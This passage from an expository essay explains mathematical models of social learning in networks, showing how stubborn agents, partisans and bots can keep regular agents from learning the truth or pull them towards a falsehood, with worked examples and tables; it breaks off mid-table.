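and they do settle on it if the inequality points the other way. D is the relative entropy of the true state from the false one, 0.081 for the coin. W is the table of weights that regular agents give to themselves and to one another. It leaves out the weights they give to partisans, so the row of an agent who hears a partisan adds up to less than one. ρ(W) is the table's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue. It measures how much influence stays among the regular agents from one round to the next: the probability that a long backward walk has not yet reached a partisan shrinks by a factor of ρ(W) at each step. With Ann alone, W is the single number 1 − w, and the condition becomes the one just derived.

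The proof follows the same steps. When the regular agents are nearly certain of the falsehood, each toss multiplies every regular agent's small belief in the truth by the same factor, and the averaging then applies W to the list of beliefs. After t rounds, the list is W^t times the starting list, multiplied by the product of all the factors. The logarithm of W^t times the starting list, divided by t, tends to ln ρ(W), and the logarithm of the product of the factors, divided by t, tends to D.

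Horstman and colleagues use the term "asymptotic learning" for settling on any belief, true or false, and "turbulent nonconvergence" for endless wavering. Regular agents who are all connected to one another can only settle together. Once a single partisan holds a false belief with certainty, however little weight it has, they cannot settle on the truth. (Partisans who are certain of the truth have a different effect.)

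To test the condition, they simulated networks in which each new agent links to a fixed number of existing ones, preferring those that already have many links. As in Ann's case, the true bias was 0.6 and the false one 0.4. For each combination of settings they generated 100 networks and ran 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tosses on each. Every regular agent divided a total weight a, between 0.1 and 0.49, equally among its neighbours.

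Here ρ(W) = 1 − aλ, where λ is an eigenvalue between the smallest and largest share of partisans that any regular agent has among its neighbours. In large, dense networks with few partisans, λ is close to the partisans' share of the population. As before, the falsehood wins if aλ exceeds 7.8%. The table gives the average λ that Horstman and colleagues found, and the weight on neighbours above which the formula, using that λ, predicts that the falsehood wins.

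| Agents | Links per new agent | Share of partisans | Average λ | Weight on neighbours needed for the falsehood to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20% | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 5 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 5 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 15 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 5 | 30% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 5 | 10% | about 0.10 | 0.78 (above the permitted range) |

Small, dense networks are somewhat easier to capture, but the share of partisans matters much more than size or density. Size makes no further difference beyond 100 agents, with λ staying at 0.18 up to 10,000. Most simulated runs ended as the formula predicts. For example, in one network of 100 agents with 20% partisans, the regular agents settled on the falsehood after about 200 rounds when a was 0.42. When a was 0.3, they wavered except for one stretch of about 100 rounds when they agreed with the partisans.

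In a summary table for a = 0.25, nearly all networks with 30% partisans settle on the falsehood. This does not fit, because at that weight λ would have to exceed 0.31, and it averages 0.27 with 30% partisans. The result would make sense if a were near the top of its range, so the stated value may be a mistake.

Horstman and colleagues conclude that it is easier for partisans to confuse a network than to persuade it. One partisan is enough to keep a network from ever settling on the truth, but for the network to settle on a falsehood, partisans have to make up at least about 15% of the population, even when regular agents give their neighbours almost half the weight.

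All of this assumes a public signal, meaning that every agent sees the same toss. If agents toss separate coins, the factors differ from agent to agent and no longer separate from the averaging, so the formula no longer gives the exact threshold. Across a large group, one round of tosses multiplies a small belief in the truth by 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4/1.5 = 1.167 on average, while a single agent's belief grows by only e^0.081 = 1.084 per round over many rounds. With private coins, regular agents therefore cannot settle on the falsehood if 1 − ρ(W) is below 7.8%, and they always do if it is above 14.3%. Between these values the outcome depends on the network. In a large group whose members listen to many others, the threshold should be close to the upper value, because averaging there mixes the beliefs of many agents who saw heads with those of many who saw tails. Under the linear rule, private evidence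 can thus raise the threshold to almost twice the value given by the public-signal formula.

### The log-linear rule: a tug-of-war in log-odds

*Learning without Recall* (2015) gives a behavioural reason why people might use the log-linear rule. When agents with a common prior first exchange beliefs, a Bayesian can work out what the others' signals imply. A person who finds this calculation natural may repeat it in every later round, as though each report were the first.

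Let L be Ann's log-odds for the true state, s Carol's fixed log-odds and y the evidence in Ann's new toss. The rule is

L(t+1) = (1 − w) L(t) + w s + y(t+1)

The tosses add 0.081 per round on average. Ann's average log-odds stop changing when

average L = s + 0.081/w

Suppose Carol gives the true state a probability of 10%, so that s = −2.20. If w = 0.1, the tosses add 0.81, so Ann's average log-odds are −1.39, which corresponds to a belief of 20%. If w = 0.01, the tosses add 8.1 and the corresponding belief is 99.7%. The tosses offset s, leaving Ann's average log-odds at zero, when w = 0.081/2.20, or about 3.7%.

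The formula also shows that Carol's opinion never counts for more than one full report, however often she repeats it. Her latest report has a weight of w, the one before it w(1 − w), and so on, and these weights add up to one. The main harm to Ann is that her own tosses fade in the same way. A toss from k rounds ago counts for only (1 − w)^k of its original value, so in total she retains about 1/w tosses' worth of evidence. With w = 0.1, that is ten tosses. At the balance point it is 27, the number she needs on average to offset one report of 10%.

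Ann's log-odds keep fluctuating around these averages because the last few tosses always matter. The table uses a normal approximation to these fluctuations to estimate how often she favours the true state in the long run.

| Weight on Carol | Belief at the average log-odds | Share of rounds in which Ann favours the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | about 98% |
| 2% | 87% | about 82% |
| 3.7% | 50% | about 50% |
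| 5% | 36% | about 33% |
| 10% | 20% | about 6% |

Between 1% and 10% Ann goes from almost always right to almost always wrong, although Carol's belief and the coin stay the same.

For a whole network, collect the regular agents' log-odds in a list x and their relative entropies in a list h. As before, W holds the weights that regular agents give one another. R holds the weights they give to stubborn agents, whose log-odds form the list s. The average log-odds then settle at

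x̄ = (I − W)⁻¹ (R s + h)

as long as every regular agent hears a stubborn one, directly or through a chain. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse (I − W)⁻¹ equals I + W + W² + …, and its entry for agents i and j is the expected number of rounds that a backward walk from i spends at j before it reaches a stubborn agent. An agent's average log-odds are therefore the average log-odds of the stubborn agents at whom the walk may end, plus the evidence the walk collects on the way, one signal's worth for each round it spends with an agent.

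Suppose Bob joins in with his own coin. Ann gives half her weight to herself, 0.4 to Bob and 0.1 to Carol, while Bob divides his equally between himself and Ann. A walk from Ann spends on average ten rounds at Ann and eight at Bob before it ends at Carol, so Ann's log-odds average −2.20 + 18 × 0.081 = −0.74. This corresponds to a belief of 32%, up from 20% without Bob, but Carol's influence still keeps it below 50%. Bob never hears Carol directly, yet his belief is only slightly higher, at 36%.

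Under the log-linear rule, a stubborn belief closer to zero lowers Ann's average log-odds on the true state more, but only in proportion to its logarithm. If Ann gives Carol a weight of 1%, Carol has to put the true state at less than 1 in 3,300 before Ann's average log-odds turn negative. If Carol's belief is exactly zero, her log-odds are minus infinity, and so are Ann's after one round, however small the weight and however many heads Ann has seen. The same happens a round later to anyone who listens to Ann. Under the linear rule, a Carol with this certainty and a weight of 1% left Ann's average belief in the truth at 0.65 or more.

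### The min rule: a delay or a veto

The min rule has no weights, so Ann cannot limit Carol's influence by giving her a small one. *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) presents a slightly simpler version of the rule than the one described earlier, leaving an agent's own last report out of the minimum. Suppose Carol again reports 0.1 for the true state and 0.9 for the false one, and Ann's private record has reached 0.999 and 0.001. The minimum is 0.1 for the true state, from Carol, and 0.001 for the false one, from Ann's own record. Rescaled, these give the true state a belief of 0.990.

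Carol has cut Ann's odds to about a tenth of what Ann's evidence supports. That factor stays the same while the evidence keeps growing, so Carol only delays Ann, by ln 10/0.081, or about 28, rounds. If Carol gave the true state one chance in a million, the delay would be about 170 rounds. Suppose Bob has no coin and hears both Ann and Carol. He starts from Ann's reduced odds, and Carol cuts them by another factor of ten, which delays him 28 more rounds. However long the chain, every agent's belief in the truth still tends to 1.

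Mitra and colleagues' theorem assumes that everybody follows the rule, but the proof also works with a stubborn agent whose belief in the truth is positive. The proof requires a positive lower bound on every agent's belief in the true state, and Carol's fixed belief may lower this bound but cannot make it zero. As low beliefs in the false state spread from informed agents, each link multiplies them by at most one over the bound, and Carol's high belief in that state never interferes. Because Carol passes on no information, the chain from an informed agent to an uninformed one must now run through regular agents.

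This protection depends on Carol's belief staying fixed. The bots of Vial and Subramanian claim more evidence every round, so their implied belief in the truth keeps falling and leaves no floor. A belief of exactly zero in the truth removes the floor immediately, because the minimum for the true state is then zero, and Ann reports complete certainty in the falsehood from the first round on. She still updates her private record by Bayes' rule, and after 100 tosses it will typically give the true state odds of about 3,300 to 1. Mitra and colleagues name stubborn individuals and ideological extremists among their reasons for adding protection against such reports to the rule.

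### When the unknown is a number

In all these cases Ann chooses between two states. In *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media*, Chen, Farokhi and colleagues (2025) study agents who estimate a number, a newspaper's position on a left–right scale. Each belief is made up of bell curves, each with a centre and a variance that measures the agent's uncertainty. In every round the agents see the same noisy reading of the true position, apply Bayes' rule and then move their centres towards those of their neighbours. The model also adds a fixed amount to every agent's variance in each round, so the agents never become completely sure.

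Chen and colleagues prove that, with one stubborn agent, each regular agent's expected estimate settles at a mixture of the truth and the stubborn opinion. For Ann alone, their formula reduces to

expected estimate = (r × truth + p × Carol's opinion)/(r + p)

where r is Ann's long-run variance divided by the variance of the noise in a reading, and p is the share of the remaining distance to Carol's opinion that Ann covers each round. In their simulations the truth is 1, the stubborn opinion is −1 and the model adds 0.1 to the variance per round. With p = 0.3, Ann's expected estimate is 0.69 when the noise has a variance of 0.1, but only 0.10 when it has a variance of 1. Noisier readings move her less, while the pull towards Carol stays the same. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a network of 50 agents in which the stubborn one was linked to half of the others. Regular agents identified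 the newspaper's position fairly accurately when the noise was low, but some could no longer do so when it was high.

The estimate stays between the two opinions only because the model keeps adding uncertainty. Without this, Ann would become surer with every reading, so each new one would move her less, while the pull towards Carol would not weaken. Ann's estimate might come close to the truth in the early rounds, but it would eventually converge to Carol's.

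## Why the network can learn the truth first and lose it later

A group that looks well informed after ten rounds may look misled after a thousand, even though its members keep receiving honest evidence. Vial and Subramanian show that in a large network where bots promote a falsehood, whether the regular agents have learned the truth depends on how rare the bots are and how long the process has run.

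### Two counts and a growing claim

The unknown in the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, such as a coin's probability of heads. In Vial and Subramanian's election example, each toss is a news story that favours one of two parties, and the time horizon T, the number of rounds after which we judge beliefs, is the length of the campaign. Every regular agent could learn θ alone by averaging its own tosses, so the network can only speed up learning or spoil it. In the model of Jadbabaie and colleagues, by contrast, some agents cannot learn without the others.

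The agents follow the two-count rule described earlier. If α stands for the count of heads, agent i's heads after round t are

αᵢ(t) = (1 − η) [αᵢ(t−1) + sᵢ(t)] + η × (average of the neighbours' α(t−1))

Here sᵢ(t) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and η is the total weight on neighbours. The formula for tails is the same, with 1 − sᵢ(t) in place of sᵢ(t).

Suppose η = 0.5 and Ann hears Bob and one bot. Ann has 6 heads and 4 tails, Bob has 5 of each, and the bot reports 0 heads and 10 tails. Ann tosses a head, which makes her own counts 7 and 4. Her neighbours average 2.5 heads and 7.5 tails. She adds half of her own counts, 3.5 and 2, to half of her neighbours' average, 1.25 and 3.75. Her new counts are 4.75 and 5.75, so her estimate drops from 0.60 to 0.45 even though she tossed a head.

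Her total rose from 10 to 10.5, the same amount the bot's total grows in a round. Every agent's total, bot or regular, grows by 1 − η per round, so a listener could not tell a bot from a regular agent by looking only at how much evidence each claims.

### How long a toss keeps its influence

After T rounds, every agent's total is about (1 − η)T, apart from its small starting counts. An agent's estimate therefore depends only on how many heads remain in its count, which the backward walk gives.

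In each round the walk stays where it is with probability 1 − η and moves to a randomly chosen neighbour with probability η. A toss enters the tosser's count with weight 1 − η. Its weight in Ann's count l rounds later is 1 − η times the probability that an l-step walk from Ann ends at the tosser. A walk that reaches a bot never leaves, and bots contribute no heads, so the tosses from l rounds ago add to Ann's count, on average, (1 − η)θ times the probability that the walk has avoided bots for l steps.

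Let p be the probability that a move to a neighbour lands on a regular agent rather than a bot. The walk then avoids bots in any one round with probability 1 − η(1 − p), and for l rounds with probability of about e^(−η(1−p)l). Adding up the heads from all T rounds and dividing by the total count cancels the factor 1 − η. What remains is θ times the average of this exponential over the horizon:

estimate ≈ θ (1 − e^(−cη))/(cη), where c = T(1 − p)

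Suppose θ = 0.6, η = 0.9 and each move has a 1% chance of meeting a bot. The table leaves out the starting counts.

| Rounds | Heads in the count | Total count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 6.6 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 100 | 0.07 |

After about 42 rounds the estimate falls below 0.5, and the typical agent thinks the coin favours tails. Randomness in the tosses adds error to these figures, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 after 100 rounds and less later.

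Vial and Subramanian use the word "forget" for the later phase. It fits single tosses but is a little misleading for the heads count as a whole, which never falls. The count climbs to a ceiling of about 6.7, where new heads replace the fading influence of old ones, while the total keeps growing.

Ann's estimate moves away from the truth because the bots' counts keep growing. If every bot reported a single tail forever, Ann would hold on average 6.7 heads, 4.4 tails from honest tosses and about one tail from the bots, so her estimate would settle near 0.55, not far from the truth. With growing counts, the bots supply nearly all of the new tails in the long run, and her estimate falls towards zero in proportion to 1/T.

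### Three outcomes in a large network

Vial and Subramanian turn this approximation into a theorem about networks whose number of regular agents, n, tends to infinity. Both T and p may change with n. They pick one regular agent at random and ask where its estimate at the horizon ends up. Their Theorem 1 distinguishes three cases:

- If T(1 − p) tends to 0, the estimate tends to θ.
- If T(1 − p) tends to a positive number c, the estimate tends to θ(1 − e^(−cη))/(cη).
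- If T(1 − p) tends to infinity, the estimate tends to 0, the value the bots promote.

"Tends to" here means convergence in probability, so the chance that the estimate misses the limit by more than any fixed margin shrinks to zero. T(1 − p) is roughly the expected number of bots a walk would meet over the horizon if it moved every round and did not stop at the first bot.

The theorem measures bots by how much of an agent's information comes from them, because an agent can have bots upstream and still be barely affected. Suppose every agent hears ten sources, and one source in a hundred is a bot. Within three steps, Ann has more than a thousand direct or indirect sources, and some of them are almost certainly bots. But a random three-step walk back through her sources has only a 3% chance of meeting one, so her estimate has barely moved.

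A corollary extends the result from the estimate to the whole belief. The two counts define a bell-shaped (Beta) distribution over possible values of θ, which narrows as the total count grows and shrinks to a single point in the limit in all three cases. In the middle case, the agents therefore become certain of a number that neither the evidence nor the bots support. With the numbers above, an agent after 500 rounds believes that θ is about 0.13, give or take 0.05, and regards the true value of 0.6 as practically impossible. The agent can't detect the error from its own confidence, because that confidence comes from the total count, which grows at the same speed with or without bots.

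### How sudden the switch is

Vial and Subramanian describe the loss of the truth as a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour when a parameter crosses a threshold. They write the horizon as T = (1 − p)^(−k) and let the bots become rarer as the network grows. If k is 0.99, T(1 − p) tends to zero and the agents learn θ, but if k is 1.01, it tends to infinity and they end at 0.

The estimate jumps only in the limit. When the chance of meeting a bot is 1%, exponents of 0.99 and 1.01 correspond to horizons of about 95 and 105 rounds, and the formula gives estimates of 0.40 and 0.39. For these exponents to give estimates of 0.57 and 0.07, the chance of meeting a bot would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In any network of realistic size, the estimate falls gradually as T grows about a hundredfold, from round 10 to round 1,000 in this example.

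The timescale does carry over to ordinary numbers. The estimate barely changes while T is far below 1/(1 − p), and it retains little of the truth once T is far above that. If bots become ten times rarer, the same decline takes ten times as long.

The weight η on neighbours has the same kind of effect, because only the product ηT(1 − p) matters. If an agent halves η from 0.9 to 0.45, it takes twice as many rounds to reach each estimate in the table. A lower η therefore delays the loss of the truth but does not prevent it, unless η is zero and the agent ignores the network. As η approaches 1, the estimate after 100 rounds is still 0.38, so most of the loss already occurs at η = 0.9.

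### Each extra bot does less

For a fixed horizon, the limiting estimate is a decreasing and convex function of c, which means that each additional bot lowers it by less than the one before. Vial and Subramanian call this diminishing returns for whoever deploys the bots. With T = 100, θ = 0.6 and η = 0.9, the estimates are:

| Chance of meeting a bot per move | Estimate | Fall from the row above |
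|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 3% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 4% | 0.16 | 0.05 |

A walk ends at the first bot it meets, and the toss loses its influence there. A second bot further along the route therefore has no additional effect on that toss.

The same curve shows that a platform removing bots from a heavily infested network gains the least from its first removals. Halving the chance from 4% to 2% raises the estimate by 0.12 but leaves it at less than half the true value. Most of the recovery comes when few bots are left.

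If the chance of meeting a bot stays above some fixed level as the network and the horizon grow, T(1 − p) tends to infinity and the typical agent ends at 0. For the agents to learn in the limit, that chance must fall to zero faster than the horizon grows.

### Who escapes

Theorem 1 concerns one agent picked at random, so it does not show how many others fare better. In the full version of their paper, Vial and Subramanian prove separately that when p does not tend to 1, the agents whose estimates do not tend to 0 make up a vanishing share of the population.

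In the running example, the average estimate gives a rough upper bound on the share of agents with estimates of 0.5 or more. Estimates cannot be negative, so if they average 0.13 after 500 rounds, that share is at most 26%. The bound falls to 13% after 1,000 rounds and to under 3% after 5,000. The true shares are probably much smaller if exposure to bots is fairly even.

A vanishing share can still be a large number of people. In a network of a hundred million, one agent in a thousand is a hundred thousand agents. The agents most likely to escape are those whose walks stay for a long time among sources that no bot reaches, but in a randomly connected network such groups of sources are rare, and they get rarer as the walk gets longer. Real communities, whose members listen mostly to one another, could protect more people, and the theorem does not apply to them.

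### A random network and a short horizon

Vial and Subramanian prove their theorem for a random network, a version of the directed configuration model. The model fixes how many regular agents each agent hears, how many hear it and how many bots it hears, then links the agents at random to match those numbers. The result applies to a typical network with those numbers of links.

Because the links are random, we can treat the network as if it were generated while the walk explores it. Each time the walk moves from a listener to a regular agent, that agent is chosen at random with probability proportional to the size of its audience. The average chance of meeting a bot is therefore the same at each new agent, and p is the average share of regular agents among an agent's sources, weighted by audience. If one agent in ten gives 10% of its attention to bots and the others give none, the chance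 of meeting a bot is 1% per move when all audiences are equal and 5% when the exposed agents have five times the average audience.

The argument fails if the walk keeps returning to agents it has already visited, because their sources are then no longer a fresh random draw. Vial and Subramanian avoid this by limiting the horizon to

T ≤ ζ log n / log b, with ζ below 1/2

where b is the average number of regular agents that a newly reached agent hears. Within T steps the walk can then reach at most about n^ζ agents, fewer than the square root of the population. A region this small looks like a branching tree, with hardly any loops. The word "local" in the paper's title refers to this: a vanishing fraction of the population determines what any one agent believes at the horizon.

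The limit on T allows fewer than three rounds in a network of a million agents who each hear ten others, and fewer than ten rounds if they each hear two. With two sources per agent, 100 rounds would require more than 10⁶⁰ agents. The figures in the tables above for 100 or more rounds are therefore approximations outside the theorem's range.

The exponential formula may still be a good guide beyond the conditions of the theorem. If every regular agent gives bots the same share of its attention, the walk has the same chance of reaching a bot at every step, whatever the network's structure and however often the walk revisits agents. The average estimate then follows the formula at any horizon. The random network and the short horizon matter when exposure is uneven, because they ensure that most agents still face nearly the same risk. Vial and Subramanian also simulated 101 rounds on four real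 networks, far beyond what the theorem permits, and the estimates still tracked p closely.

Vial and Subramanian need several further assumptions:

- The average audience and the average squared audience must settle at finite values as the network grows. This may be a poor fit for platforms on which a few accounts reach a large part of the public.
- An agent picked at random must be no more exposed to bots, on average, than agents weighted by audience. The assumption suits bots that seek out influential accounts.
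- Two walks from the same agent must have a real chance of parting. It is enough that everybody hears at least two sources. If each agent heard only one, the walk would have no choices to make, and each agent's fate would depend on whether its single chain of sources led to a bot.

The horizon must also grow with n, if only slowly, since no agent can learn θ exactly from a fixed number of tosses.

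Vial and Subramanian give an example that meets all these conditions, in which the agents first learn the truth and then forget it. The chance of meeting a bot is 1/√(log n), and the estimate is examined at times (log n)^(1/4) and (log n)^(3/4). As n grows, the estimate approaches θ at the first time and 0 at the second. For a network of five million agents, the chance is about 25% and the two times are rounds 2 and 8. With θ = 0.6 and η = 0.9, the formula gives estimates of roughly 0.48 and 0.28. The estimate falls, as it does in the limit, but neither value is near its limit because log n grows so slowly.

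### A fixed network with unlimited time

Proposition 1 in the same paper shows that in a fixed network, every regular agent's estimate tends to 0 with probability one over time, whatever θ is. The result requires only that a bot can influence every regular agent, directly or through a chain.

Because the network is finite, there is a number of rounds m such that, from any regular agent, the walk reaches a bot within m rounds with probability at least some δ > 0. The probability that the walk has not yet reached a bot is therefore at most 1 − δ after m rounds, at most (1 − δ)² after 2m rounds, and so on. Summed over all rounds, this probability is at most m/δ. The heads count therefore never exceeds (1 − η)m/δ plus whatever the agents started with. The total count grows without bound, so the ratio of heads to total tends to zero.

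This argument doesn't depend on the value of θ, so the ceiling holds even if every toss by a regular agent lands heads. In the running example, that would raise the count to about 11, and after 1,000 rounds the estimate would still be only 0.11.

The proposition holds with even a single bot, but the effect can take a very long time to appear. Suppose each of a million agents hears ten others, and one agent also hears a bot. If audiences are equal and the network is well mixed, the chance of meeting the bot is about one in eleven million per move. With η = 0.9, the typical estimate then takes about 12 million rounds to fall from 0.6 to 0.38. At one round a day, that is more than 33,000 years, so the proposition has no bearing on any campaign within the members' lifetimes.

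### What the limit hides

Earlier work mostly studied where beliefs end up, so it could not distinguish a network that a bot captures within a month from one that stays close to the truth for millennia. In *Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization*, Azzimonti and Fernandes study nearly the same two-count rule, with bots of two opposite persuasions. According to Vial and Subramanian, the paper's theoretical results cover only networks without bots, and its simulations with bots all run to one long horizon, so they don't show the effect of timing. Researchers still usually study eventual convergence, and Oukaci and colleagues define learning by it in 2026.

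The standard tools also depend on long horizons. Centrality, which gave the learning rate under the log-linear rule, describes where a backward walk spends its time once it has run long enough that its position no longer depends on where it started. In a network with bots, the walk ends up at a bot. One earlier model of unusually forceful agents could still use the standard method because it assumed that even they occasionally listen to someone. Vial and Subramanian add that the method would fail on their random networks even without bots. The walk's position still depends on its starting point at the horizon, and until shortly before that dependence disappears, the distribution of its position can be as far as possible from the long-run distribution. So an agent's estimate at the horizon reflects its own surroundings, and centralities computed for the whole network don't predict it.

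Badri, Heidergott and Lindner (2022), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks with Fake News*, find a similar contrast between the short and the long run in a different model. Their regular agents receive noisy signals and then repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, while bots spread biased information. The final consensus jumps as soon as there are any bots, and a few bots do as much harm to it as many. The size of the jump doesn't depend on the layout of the network or the bots' positions in it. But before reaching that consensus, the network goes through a nearly stationary phase, which can reduce the harm.

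Vial and Subramanian assume that all bots push the same extreme value with the same growing count, all regular agents have equally good coins, and the links never change. They leave open what happens without these assumptions, and how rules that combine Bayes' rule with other kinds of averaging behave when some agents are stubborn, especially where the agents may learn more slowly than the stubborn agents' bias spreads.

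Small examples partly explain why a network using the log-linear rule can learn the truth and then lose it. In the earlier example, Ann gives a tenth of her weight to Carol, who always reports 0.1 for the true state, and Bob hears Carol only through Ann. If everyone but Carol starts at even odds, Bob's average log-odds favour the truth for three rounds, then favour the falsehood and settle at a level equivalent to a 36% belief in the truth. Bob learns the truth first and loses it later because Carol's opinion takes time to reach him.

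When Ann hears Carol directly, a fixed report produces no such reversal. With a weight of 1% on Carol, Ann's average log-odds rise steadily towards 5.9, a belief of 99.7%. It is a different matter if Carol's claim grows as a bot's does. Suppose her log-odds start at zero and fall by 0.081 per round, as much as Ann's own tosses add. Ann's average log-odds after t rounds are then

0.081 × (2S − t), with S = (1 − 0.99^t)/0.01

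where S is the number of tosses' worth of evidence that Ann retains. They climb to 2.5, a belief of 92%, after about 69 rounds. They are back at zero after about 160, and from then on Ann grows ever more certain of the falsehood, at a speed that approaches 0.081 per round. So the slow rise and fall does not depend on the two-count rule. It needs only a listener whose old evidence fades and a stubborn agent whose claims keep growing.

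## How the shape of the network carries or limits stubborn beliefs

Bots influence other agents but are not influenced by them. Influence between whole groups is often one-way too, as when celebrities have millions of followers but read posts from almost none of them. The layout of these one-way links determines whose beliefs spread and how quickly, and even a few links in the other direction can change the outcome.

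A sending group is a set of agents who can all influence one another and who hear nobody outside the group. Receivers are agents who hear a sending group, directly or through a chain, but cannot influence it. A stubborn agent is a sending group of one. A larger sending group may consist of regular agents with good evidence, but it affects its receivers in much the same way. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) shows that when agents average opinions and receive no signals, the first opinion of any agent who hears a stubborn agent has no effect on the outcome. This holds even if the stubborn agent is only partly stubborn or is heard only indirectly. An agent who wants to lead the others must therefore avoid such influence.

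### When senders fix the receivers' beliefs

In *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, Salami, Ying and Sayed (2016) study receivers who also get private signals. Their agents use the linear rule, except that each agent averages the beliefs its neighbours hold after the current round's signals, instead of their beliefs from the round before. Each group has its own true state. For example, it may be raining where the senders live and dry where the receivers live.

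Each sending group learns its own true state, because it is strongly connected. The receivers fall under "total influence" if none of them can tell, from its own signals, any sending group's true state from its own. A receiver's belief in a state then tends to the probability that a backward walk from that receiver ends in a sending group with that true state. In matrix form,

receivers' limiting beliefs = (I − W)⁻¹ R × senders' limiting beliefs

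where W again holds the weights that receivers give one another and R the weights they give to senders.

Suppose Carol is certain of state A and Dan is certain of state B. Ann and Bob live in state C, but their coins behave the same way in all three states. Ann gives half her weight to herself, a quarter to Bob and a quarter to Carol. Bob gives half to himself, 0.4 to Ann and 0.1 to Dan. If a and b are their limiting beliefs in Carol's state, then

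a = 0.5a + 0.25b + 0.25 and b = 0.5b + 0.4a

which gives a = 5/6 and b = 2/3. The rest of their belief goes to Dan's state, and both give their own true state zero. Bob hears Dan and never hears Carol, yet he finds Carol's state twice as likely as Dan's. He pays four times as much attention to Ann as to Dan, and Ann hears Carol.

The proof tracks minus the logarithm of the total belief that each receiver gives to the senders' states, here A and B. This value is zero once the receiver has ruled out every other state. A toss does not raise it on average, because A and B predict the receiver's tosses as well as the truth does. After averaging, it is at most the weighted average of the neighbours' values. The senders' values tend to zero, and the receivers always give the senders some attention, so the receivers' values tend to zero too. From then on the tosses cannot distinguish the remaining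 states, and only averaging with the senders still changes the receivers' beliefs.

Ann and Bob cannot detect the error from their own coins, because they forecast their tosses correctly. Correct forecasts lead to the truth in a strongly connected network, but not in this one. Receivers can also benefit under the same formula. If Carol and Dan were both certain of C, Ann and Bob would learn it from them despite their useless coins.

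The outcome is different if a receiver's coin has a different chance of heads in each state. Salami and colleagues give the example of a receiver that puts weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on two senders and 0.7 on itself. Its coin lands heads with probability 0.8 in its own true state, 0.4 in the first sender's state and 0.3 in the second's. They prove that its belief never settles. A settled belief would have to stay the same after a head and after a tail. Averaging removes 30% of the receiver's belief in its own state every round, and no fixed belief above zero can make up that loss after both results, so its belief in that state would have to be zero. Even then, a head would move the receiver towards the first sender's state and a tail towards the second's.

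In this example, the senders do not drive the receiver's belief in its own state to zero. When that belief is close to zero, its logarithm grows by at least 0.07 per round on average. Averaging also keeps the belief from exceeding 0.7.

Senders regain control over receivers that give little weight to their own evidence. In a variant of the rule, an agent moves only a fraction γ of the way from its old belief to the one given by Bayes' rule. Salami and colleagues prove that when γ is small, each receiver's belief ends up close to its value under total influence, however informative its signals. The gap is at most γ times the average number of rounds that the backward walk spends among receivers. That number is 5 for Ann and 6 for Bob, so with γ = 0.01 their beliefs would end up within 0.05 and 0.06 of their values under total influence, even with excellent coins.

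### The log-linear rule makes receivers choose

Matta, Bordignon and colleagues (2019), in *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs*, analyse the same kind of network under the log-linear rule. Each receiver becomes certain of a single state, and its own evidence, however good, has no effect on which one.

This happens because the senders keep collecting signals, so their claims grow as a bot's do and eventually outweigh the limited evidence a receiver retains. Carol's report in the earlier contest with Ann could not do this because it was fixed.

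The state on which receiver k settles is the one that minimises

Dₖ(θ) = Σₗ ωₗₖ × (relative entropy of sender l's actual signals from what θ predicts)

where ωₗₖ is sender l's share of the long-run influence on k. These shares add up to one. The receiver thus picks the state that best fits the senders' data, weighted by influence. A sender who feeds in fake data counts as much as an honest one.

In an example from Matta and colleagues, everyone tries to work out whether a bell curve with variance 1 is centred on −Δ, 0 or +Δ. One sending group's readings centre on −Δ and the other's on +Δ. The relative entropy between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres. Carol and Dan represent the two groups, and x is Carol's share of the influence, which is 5/6 for Ann and 2/3 for Bob.

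| Possible centre | Dₖ | For Ann | For Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| −Δ (Carol's) | 2Δ²(1 − x) | 0.33Δ² | 0.67Δ² |
| 0 (nobody's) | 0.5Δ² | 0.50Δ² | 0.50Δ² |
| +Δ (Dan's) | 2Δ²x | 1.67Δ² | 1.33Δ² |

Ann becomes certain of Carol's state, while Bob becomes certain of the middle state, 0, which nobody promotes. A sender needs more than 75% of the influence on a receiver to make the receiver certain of the sender's state. If both senders have less than that, the middle state wins because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so Dan's data count four times as heavily against −Δ as against 0. Under the linear rule, with uninformative signals of his own, Bob would instead split his belief between the two extremes and put none on the middle state.

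The 75% threshold depends on there being a middle state. With only two states, Carol wins if her share of the influence times the evidence in one of her signals exceeds the same product for Dan. If their data are equally good, she needs more than half of the influence. Dan could still win Bob over if his signals were more than twice as informative as hers.

Matta and colleagues also simulated larger groups. When one sending group was three times the size of the other and receivers were equally likely to link to members of either, three receivers adopted the larger group's state. A fourth, on whom that group had only 64.5% of the influence, chose the middle state. When the groups were the same size but receivers had a 90% chance of linking to each member of one group and a 10% chance of linking to each member of the other, all receivers followed the group they heard more. With equal sizes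 and equal chances, they became fully confident of the middle state.

### How far senders can steer receivers

Senders may be able to change how much attention receivers pay them, for instance through advertising. In *Belief Control Strategies for Interactions over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, Salami, Ying and Sayed (2018) ask which beliefs senders could then produce in receivers under total influence and the linear rule. They first hold fixed the attention that receivers pay to one another. This also fixes each receiver's total attention to senders, so advertising can only change how the receiver divides that attention among them.

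The amount a sending group must supply to a receiver is the receiver's target belief in that group's state minus what the receiver would get from itself and its fellow receivers if they all held their target beliefs. A set of target beliefs is attainable if and only if, for every receiver, this amount is positive for each group the receiver hears and zero for each group it does not hear.

Suppose Ann and Bob can now both hear Carol and Dan, with the same total weights on senders as before, 0.25 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob. The extreme divisions of attention give these beliefs in Carol's state:

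| Ann's outside attention | Bob's outside attention | Ann's belief | Bob's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
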